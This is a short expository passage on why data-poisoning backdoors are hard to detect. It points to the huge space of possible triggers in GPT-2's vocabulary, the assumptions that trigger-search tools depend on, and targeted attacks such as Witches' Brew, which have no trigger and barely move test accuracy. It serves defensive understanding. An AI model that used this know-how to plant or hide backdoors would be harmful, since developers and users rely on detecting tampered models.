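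All of this assumes that the developer knows what the attack does. The developer may be able to learn a trigger from confirmed poisoned documents, but not the trigger of a second attack that nobody has noticed. Guessing won't find that trigger because there are too many possibilities. GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about 127 trillion triggers of just three tokens. Programs that search for a trigger inside the model can narrow this down, but only by relying on assumptions about the trigger's form.

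A targeted attack like Witches' Brew has no trigger to search for. It makes the model misclassify one photograph the attacker chose, which lowers accuracy on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images by 0.01 percentage points.
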